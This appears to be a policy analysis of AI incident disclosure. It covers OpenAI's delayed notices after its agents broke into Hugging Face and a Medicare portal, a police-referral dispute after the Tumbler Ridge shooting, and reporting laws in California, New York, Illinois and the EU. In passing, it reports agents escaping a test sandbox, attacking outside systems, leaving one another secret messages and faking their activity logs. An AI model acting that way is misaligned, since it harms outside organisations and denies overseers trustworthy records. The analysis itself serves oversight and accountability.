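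Kwon's new rule seems right for this case. Services Australia did its own checks anyway, and it could have started them in August if it had received a two-line message naming the server and the date. The rule would also produce more false alarms. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* lists three other Australian websites that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, thought the agents might have interacted with, and his deputy later described those visits as apparently normal. Three unnecessary e-mails are worth sending to close a security hole a month earlier, though an agency that received 300 might start ignoring them.

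OpenAI also chose a poor address for its notice. Somebody did read that mailbox, whereas the invented AI company in the opening example sent its notice to a retired engineer. But OpenAI could also have contacted the Signals Directorate, which was working with Services Australia within a day of hearing about the break-in. Kwon promised the inquiry that OpenAI would in future use all the right channels, so that several parts of a government learn of an incident.

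Albanese announced the break-in 14 days after OpenAI's e-mail and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI was not solely responsible for the public silence during those two weeks. The released documents show that the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would publish before the government was ready, and that the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A victim may have good reasons to ask for time, such as needing to repair a system, although this portal had been offline since September 15. Judging a developer only by when it publishes can mean blaming it for a delay that the victim wanted.

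### Seventeen thousand posts on a wiki

By contrast, OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not disclosed another case from the same period, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day before, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history.

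The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI treated the break-in at Hugging Face as a security incident, for which it had a procedure, and the wiki posts as something closer to a research finding. NASA's booster managers similarly chose not to class O-ring erosion as an anomaly. The wiki posts showed agents leaving messages on an outside website, and other developers could have used that information to look for the same behaviour, although the posts did far less damage than the break-in and arguably ranked below it. OpenAI argued that no clear standard existed for reporting such behaviour, but The Next Web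 points out that the company had signed a European code with deadlines for serious incidents.

### What outsiders were allowed to see

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of those terms. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note.

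They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196 transcripts, some duplicates, covering agents that had used the message board. To check whether anything important was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack.

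The researchers had unusually good access, and the extra visits led them to revise their report substantially. But they could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. There was too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of it. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

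The terms also excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the attack, whether its safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs would be enough. The researchers did not examine the warning signs of May or check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before publication. The account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. The company had hired outside specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings, but they were assisting its lawyers. OpenAI's admissions are fairly credible because they make it look bad, but it may have left out other mistakes.

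METR had asked for a broader investigation. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and test whether the developer's remedies address them, which could take weeks or months. METR accepts that a narrower inquiry can establish basic facts sooner. An inquiry into delayed warnings would also need access to internal messages and to the staff who handled the alerts, because agents' transcripts cannot show why a person decided to let a test continue.

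In Australia, Parliament obtained almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, and the public knows from these that the notice sat unread for a day and a half. The public has no comparable record of the 29 days at OpenAI.

### Was later notice faster?

The developers took longer to notify those affected with each successive discovery: less than a day for Hugging Face, three days for Anthropic's victims, and at least 29 days for Services Australia. The delays grew even after OpenAI had publicly called the first incident unprecedented, but the cases differ too much to show a trend. The attack on Hugging Face was serious and already public, while the Medicare break-in was weeks old when OpenAI found it, and Australian officials rated its impact as low.

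OpenAI was also working through a large backlog. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search its records for more cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that the review would go back to November 2025. A company that finds many old cases at once will look slow even if it handles each one sensibly, but it can still send a short notice before it finishes investigating.

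Most of the changes that OpenAI announced in August concern warnings inside the company. Its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Under that rule, they would probably have paused the test that set off the alert on June 27. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the company had already used what it learned from the attack to improve that monitoring, which weakens the evidence.

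The August plan commits OpenAI only to settling who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate", and sets no deadline. Kwon went further in October, promising immediate notice and regular updates. Anthropic temporarily halted some AI training, tightened security and reorganised, according to an AI-written OECD summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

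OpenAI also set targets for publishing incidents. They were six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation, according to an Australian official's e-mail of September 18 that cites news reports. Counted from August 12, the longer target would have expired on August 28, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But if the company decides when an incident is ready, it also decides when the six days begin. A deadline for first notifying the victim, counted from the first internal record of the break-in, would be harder to extend.

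OpenAI could show whether it is keeping Kwon's promise by publishing when its staff first recorded each incident and when they told the organisation involved. It could do this for all of the 100 or more organisations it has notified without naming them.

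## When should an AI company warn the police about a user?

In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a teenager who had been discussing gun violence with ChatGPT, but decided not to tell the Canadian police. On February 10, 2026, the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

A mistaken warning does more harm when it concerns a person than when it concerns a server. An unnecessary call to the police about a user can bring armed officers to the home of someone writing a crime novel, whereas an engineer who gets an unnecessary e-mail about a security hole loses an afternoon.

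### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI explained how it had handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, software flagged the user's account, and staff then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her, because they did not see "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

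Van Rootselaar also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar shot her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that 27 people were injured. Eleven days after the attack, The Wall Street Journal revealed the 2025 ban and reported that some employees had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

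British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province's main allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). No court has tested this allegation. Families, survivors and the local school district have also sued, and they claim that two reviewers considered the threat credible (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas*, 2026).

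| | What OpenAI acknowledges | What plaintiffs or journalists allege |
|---|---|---|
| The first account | It broke the rules on violence | It discussed an attack on a famous shopping mall |
| The decision in June 2025 | Staff considered a referral, but the case fell short of the threshold | Two reviewers wanted to contact the police, and leaders overruled them |
| The second account | It existed, and OpenAI's systems missed it | ChatGPT discussed guns with her there and advised her on how to avoid another flag |
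| The effect of a warning | Under its revised rules, OpenAI would refer the first account | One telephone call could have prevented the killings |

The allegation about OpenAI's leaders has less independent support than its repetition suggests. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post relaying a Guardian report, notes that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper and the lawsuit may therefore have the same few sources. The allegation is also compatible with OpenAI's version, because managers can decide that a case falls below the threshold even when reviewers recommend a referral. If that happened, the reviewers spoke up but managers overruled them, as happened to the engineers before the Challenger launch.

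Owen (2026), in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had fought to keep the chat logs secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on December 8, 2026, with some material redacted, including instructions for making weapons. The logs can show what the reviewers had in front of them in June 2025, but finding out who overruled whom would take OpenAI's internal messages.

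OpenAI has also resisted a Canadian regulator. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked the company for details of its policies and of ChatGPT's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on October 30 that OpenAI had asked a court to review the order. The company may have sound legal objections, but eight months after the first request the commissioner still could not check OpenAI's account against the company's records.

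### A looser threshold

In OpenAI's old threshold, "credible" excludes users who are only fantasising, and "imminent" excludes those who may act one day but not soon. Reviewers who apply the threshold strictly have to wait until a user has typed out most of a plan, but people planning a murder have little reason to tell a chatbot when they will act.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible with help from specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers can now refer a user to the police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. In one invented case, a man writes that he will shoot his supervisor on Friday and that he has a rifle. Reviewers would refer him under either version of the criteria. In another, a man asks about guns for weeks, imagines a school shooting in detail and writes that he can't go on much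 longer. He has named no school or date, so reviewers probably would not have referred him under the old criteria, but they might under the new ones.

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the June 2025 account is less informative than it sounds, because whoever reassessed the account knew what its owner had done. A fairer test would have reviewers who had never heard of the case assess the account mixed in with 100 others that OpenAI banned for violent content. If they referred it along with 90 of the others, they would have referred the right user mainly because the new criteria cover nearly every account in the set.

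O'Leary dated the work with the specialists to "several months" before her letter of February 26, so OpenAI may have loosened some of its criteria before the shooting. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. There are far fewer of those than users overall, and staff had already reviewed at least some of them. An organisation that lowers its threshold should probably recheck the cases that fell just below the old one.

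OpenAI has defended its original judgement in court. According to Infobae, the company argues that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This is good evidence that nobody at OpenAI could have predicted an attack on that school, but weaker evidence that she posed no danger, because the company has since decided that a user can be worth reporting even if they haven't named a target.

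O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but her letter contains no figures. Outsiders can't tell from it whether the new criteria raised referrals from 10 a year to 20 or to 10,000. The most useful figures would be how many accounts staff review, how many they refer, and how many of those referrals lead the police to a real danger. Only the police know the last figure, so a company that wants to learn from its referrals needs them to report back.

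She also agreed to Canadian ministers' request to set up direct contacts with the country's police. This is a sensible way to fix a step that often fails. But OpenAI was slow to apply the idea elsewhere. Seven months later, it sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a mailbox for tips from the public.

### Ten planners among 100 million users

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 10 of them are planning an attack. The company's software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000. The number of innocent users it flags is

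99,999,990 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10,000.

If the company forwarded every flag, the police would receive about 10,000 false reports and 9 true ones, so roughly one report in 1,100 would concern a real attack. At 20 hours per report, investigating them all would take about 200,000 hours, more than 100 officers could work in a year. Officers would start skimming the reports and might well miss the 9 true ones.

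Human reviewers improve these numbers a great deal. Suppose a lenient team reports 8 of the 9 real planners and one in 100 of the users flagged by mistake, while a strict team, which requires a detailed plan, reports 3 of the 9 and one in 2,000 of those flagged by mistake.

| | Planners reported | Innocent users reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
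| Lenient review | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Strict review | 3 | 5 | 38% |

At half an hour per flag, review takes about 5,000 hours a year, or three full-time employees, which is a trivial expense for a company with 100 million users. The larger burden falls on users, because strangers read the private conversations of 10,000 people who were not planning anything. Review also loses some real planners whom the software had caught, one with the lenient team and six with the strict team.

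If the company moves from strict to lenient review, it reports 5 more people who are planning attacks and 95 more who are innocent. If the police stop half of the attacks they hear about, they make 38 extra visits to innocent users for each extra attack they prevent. Most people would probably accept 38 polite conversations at the door to prevent a school shooting, but far fewer would accept 38 armed raids. The right threshold therefore depends partly on how the police respond to a report, which the company doesn't control.

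These figures may overstate the reviewers' accuracy. The software has already screened out the obviously harmless conversations, so the ones it flags tend to look like planning, and reviewers have only the text to judge by. If the lenient team rejected only 90% of false flags instead of 99%, it would report 1,000 innocent people along with its 8 planners, and less than 1% of its reports would be about actual planners.

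Base rates are a strong argument against sending automatic flags straight to the police, but they matter much less in a case like Van Rootselaar's. In the example, a randomly chosen user has a one in 10 million chance of planning an attack, while a user whom lenient reviewers want to refer has about a one in 14 chance. If the plaintiffs are right, her account had reached that stage in June 2025, when two people had read it and wanted to alert the police.

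### When therapists had to warn

Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the victims, argues that OpenAI had a duty to protect third parties. Infobae reports that OpenAI filed its reply in November as part of a request to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. The company contends that it had no duty to alert the police and that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under Californian law. It also argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects conversations with chatbots.

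Therapists come into the argument because of a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly but let him go because they thought he seemed rational. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them.

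The campus police had received the kind of call that British Columbia believes would have prevented the killings in Tumbler Ridge. The RCMP might have done better, particularly if officers had found that a troubled teenager could get guns. But a report to the police only passes the problem to somebody with more power to investigate it. OpenAI argued that the trial should take place in British Columbia because the case involves the province's police, mental health care, gun regulation and schools. That argument serves the company, but it is also a fair list of the services that would have had to act on a warning.

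California later limited the therapist's duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Stacey might therefore struggle even if the court treated OpenAI as a therapist, because the company says Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school. Poddar's therapist in Berkeley could work out whom he meant, but a reviewer reading about a famous mall could not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge and could only have told the police about the user.

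Other states adopted their own versions of the duty. Some made it mandatory, while others left the decision to the therapist. The economist Griffin Edwards used these differences in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) to estimate the effect on homicide. He compared changes in homicide rates in states that adopted such laws with changes over the same years in states that had not. This accounts for lasting differences between states and for changes that affect the whole country. He found that mandatory duties were associated with about 5% more homicides.

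The proposed explanation is that a duty to warn interferes with treatment. Patients who know that a therapist may report them hide their violent thoughts or stay away altogether, and therapists who fear a lawsuit avoid patients who might be dangerous. Some people who would otherwise have got help go without it, and a few of them kill someone.

A 5% increase in homicides is a lot to attribute to these laws. If people who are in therapy, or would be without the law, commit a tenth of all homicides, the number they commit would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. The states also did not adopt their laws at random. Many did so in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the crack cocaine trade pushed homicide up and then down at different times in different places, and comparing states can't fully separate the effect of the laws from that of crack. Homicide rates also can't show whether any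 patient kept quiet. The study is a good reason to take deterrence seriously, but I would not rely on the size of its estimate.

Even a much smaller effect could matter for a chatbot, because it has so many users. In the example above, lenient review leads to 8 true reports, and the police stop 4 attacks. Suppose that news of the reporting also leads 100,000 troubled users to stop confiding in the chatbot, and that this raises each user's chance of attacking somebody by 1 in 25,000. This would cause 4 more attacks and cancel the benefit.

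That calculation depends on confiding in a chatbot being helpful, and for some users it may be harmful. Judge Corley said a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot engaged with her violent fantasies. Someone who gives up conversations like these loses less than a patient who gives up a good therapist. They may also move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, where they could continue the conversations without the police hearing about them.

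### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. It would regulate large social media and chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise them. As introduced, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) does not require companies to tell the police about a dangerous user.

| Question | What the bill provides |
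|---|---|
| When should a company call the police? | The Commission must publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP |
| What happens when a user expresses an intention to kill? | The chatbot must break off at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available |
| What must a company disclose? | Its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", how often it did so and which agencies it told |
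| Must it search for harmful content? | Not proactively |

The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is considerably lower than OpenAI's old one because the danger need not be imminent, but the guidelines would not be binding. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the transparency rules require companies to publish their policies and statistics, but not to report incidents. Companies that break the binding rules could face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and larger fines for the most serious offences.

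The bill also requires chatbot companies to take any measures that later regulations set for users who express an intention to kill. That wording seems broad enough to let regulators make police reports compulsory without a new act of Parliament.

The disclosure rules partly satisfy those who would prefer published thresholds and outside checks to a duty to report. Companies would have to publish the number of referrals, which O'Leary's letter left out, unless this could harm an investigation. The words "if any" weaken the rules, because a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The public version would also omit the circumstances of each referral, as would any data that independent researchers obtained through the Commission. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it leaves the Commission as the only outside body able to judge whether a company refers the right people.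 The Commission would see the referrals a company made, but not necessarily the cases where reviewers wanted to call the police and managers refused.

Employees could bring such cases to the Commission themselves, and it would have to keep their names confidential if they asked. But the bill gives the right to make these submissions to "a person in Canada", so reviewers working in California would apparently not have it. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the province had sued in California because that was where OpenAI decided not to report Van Rootselaar.

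Critics think the bill already goes too far. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article, predicts that unclear duties and large penalties will lead companies to monitor conversations more closely and report more of them to the police. The prediction about monitoring seems right. A chatbot can't interrupt every user who expresses an intention to kill unless software assesses every message, so the crisis rule requires monitoring in practice, whatever the bill provides about proactive searches. The increase in police reports is less certain, because the bill has no penalty for failing to call the police. Still, a company that fears another lawsuit like British Columbia's may report too much to be safe, as banks do with suspicious payments.

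Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists free expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights that the bill may affect. Canadian law allows limits on these rights that the government can justify, so the bill may affect them without violating them.

Sharma wants more than the bill offers. When she left office in November after her party lost an election, she asked the incoming government to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing Ottawa for AI-related changes to the Criminal Code, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

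Parliament could also choose a narrower duty that applies only when a company's trained reviewers recommend a referral. This would cover the events of June 2025 as the plaintiffs describe them, without sending the police large numbers of automatic flags. But companies might discourage reviewers from recommending referrals, or employ fewer reviewers. The Commission would therefore need to see a sample of the cases that reviewers had closed, and company managers would need to record their reasons whenever they overruled a recommendation.

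In November 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, which could amend it before it went through its remaining stages in the House and then the Senate. Some witnesses urged the committee on November 19 to move quickly, as CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the same committee, according to HeadTopics' *Minister Anandasangaree Warns of Online Radicalization of Canadian Youth*. Regulations would later set much of the detail, including how many users a chatbot must have before the rules apply to it. DLA Piper expected in June that some provisions could be years away from taking effect even if the vote was quick.

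## What does the law require AI developers to report?

Canada's Bill C-34 would let companies decide when to call the police. Laws on the most capable AI models are stricter and require developers to report certain incidents to a government. But the three American laws define those incidents so narrowly that, according to California officials, OpenAI did not have to report that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

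### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York and Illinois have copied much of it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to report serious incidents, and the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta refused.

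| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of frontier models | As in California | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What counts | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require injury or catastrophic harm | As in California | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
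| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and its attorney general | The European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
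| Near misses | Only some cases in which a model deceives its developer | As in California | As in California | No |
| Internal use | Yes, if the incident qualifies | As in California | As in California | Unclear before a model goes on the market |
| Who else learns of it | Possibly the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government; anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | As in California, with the summary from 2029 | No routine sharing with other developers |

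*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's rules. State laws also differ on when the reporting period starts. California counts from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in because it wanted to understand the facts first. That would be a weak justification in Illinois, where the first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, and the developer can amend it later.

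The start date for Illinois's duties is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, but the act applies that date to published safety frameworks and audits, and its section on incidents has no start date of its own.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the smallest of them takes in more than the maximum fine each day, on average. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the section on fines doesn't apply to them. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to PolicyRisk. The EU can fine developers of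 general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, but this power began only on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Which words let the break-in through?

In California, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Somebody obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
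2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. OpenAI's agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but the break-in was too small to fall into this category, since it injured nobody and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

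These thresholds produce some odd results. A developer has to file a report if its agent escapes and injures one person, but probably doesn't if a criminal uses its chatbot's advice to poison 40 people. In the second case, the developer never lost control of the model and the number of victims is too low.

Deception is the only one of the four that can count without either an injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and it provides the best argument that OpenAI should have had to report. The law excludes deception only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A test of hacking ability doesn't call for agents to leave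 one another secret messages or fake parts of their own activity logs, but according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, these agents did both.

The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law does not specify how large an increase is material. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to cheat on a test did not come close to killing 50 people. California's attorney general, the only person who can sue for a fine under this law, has announced an investigation into the break-in, so a court may eventually have to decide what the phrase means.

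Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI published its technical report 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill counted incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

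The answer would probably be the same in New York and Illinois as in California, because all three use essentially the same definition. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the act. Those rules could explain what the deception clause covers.

OpenAI notified authorities in Europe about the attack on Hugging Face, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Under the AI Act alone, it would have been debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the Act's list of harms concentrates on death, serious damage and violated rights. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and does not require that anyone be injured or that the damage reach a minimum cost. A developer could still dispute whether a breach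 was "serious". It could also argue that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and not yet on the market, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The notice therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI thought it had a duty to report or was being careful.

None of the American laws would have required a report in the invented water pump case, because nobody had been hurt and no model had deceived anyone when the analyst noticed the customer's questions.

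### Reports that do not wait for an incident

Large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Illinois has a similar rule.

These confidential summaries matter because developers can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it, and California requires a public report on a model's risks only when the developer makes the model available to others. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the confidential summary would have been the main way for the state to learn about its dangers.

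But a summary can include only what the company has assessed. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with the July 5 outage did not know about the agents' message board, so a summary written that week would have left it out. The state must also restrict the summaries to officials with "a specific need to know", the kind of rule the 9/11 Commission criticised. California's original bill would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement.

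Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Auditors check whether the developer followed the law's rules on frameworks and public reports, and examine its internal controls. If nobody acts on an alert, as happened at OpenAI in June, auditors might find out, but possibly not until months later.

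### Can staff go around their managers?

California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the new law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has the power to investigate. If she later sues over her dismissal and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

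Large developers must also run an internal channel where employees who are afraid to be identified can report anonymously. They must update the person who made the report every month on what they have found and done, so employees who expect to be ignored get a reply. They must also inform directors and senior officers every quarter, except anyone the report accuses.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who maintain an AI company's internal software may be the first to see that agents have taken it over, but they may not have that job. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments removed protection from contractors, among others. The law would therefore not protect staff at an outside testing company such as Irregular,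 where Anthropic's three incidents began.

Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. That law is less useful when an incident falls below the reporting threshold, because the company can then legally stay silent. The threshold also limits employees whose jobs qualify them for the protection covering catastrophic risks. The OpenAI reviewers who reportedly wanted to warn the Canadian police about one teenager would have struggled to use that protection, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

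The list of permitted recipients does not include the organisation in danger. If an OpenAI employee had telephoned Hugging Face in June, this part of the law would not have protected them for making the call.

Illinois also requires whistleblower protections, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. None of the RAISE Act's ten sections is devoted to whistleblower protections. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees, and it can also protect someone who goes public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act on their report.

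### What happens to a report after it arrives

In California, developers send reports to an office that usually responds to fires, floods and earthquakes. The office must review the reports, but the law does not require it to employ anybody who understands AI models. Illinois also uses an emergency agency. New York seems better placed to build expertise because it is creating a dedicated office and charging developers for it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. PolicyRisk adds that this office can introduce further requirements, such as follow-up reports after an incident and plans for sharing information. The office opens on January 1, 2027, so it has no record to judge yet.

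California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but don't have to. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law doesn't list other developers, victims or foreign governments as recipients. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare break-in to California, state officials could have passed the report to the federal government, but the law gives them no explicit power to tell Australia. Only the yearly summary might reach other developers, and by then the same weakness could have caused several more incidents.

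The public does not know how many reports California has received. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". A published count of zero could mean either that companies were breaking the law or that no incident had met the reporting threshold, which even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet.

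### No federal law yet

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law as of early December 2026. President Trump's administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

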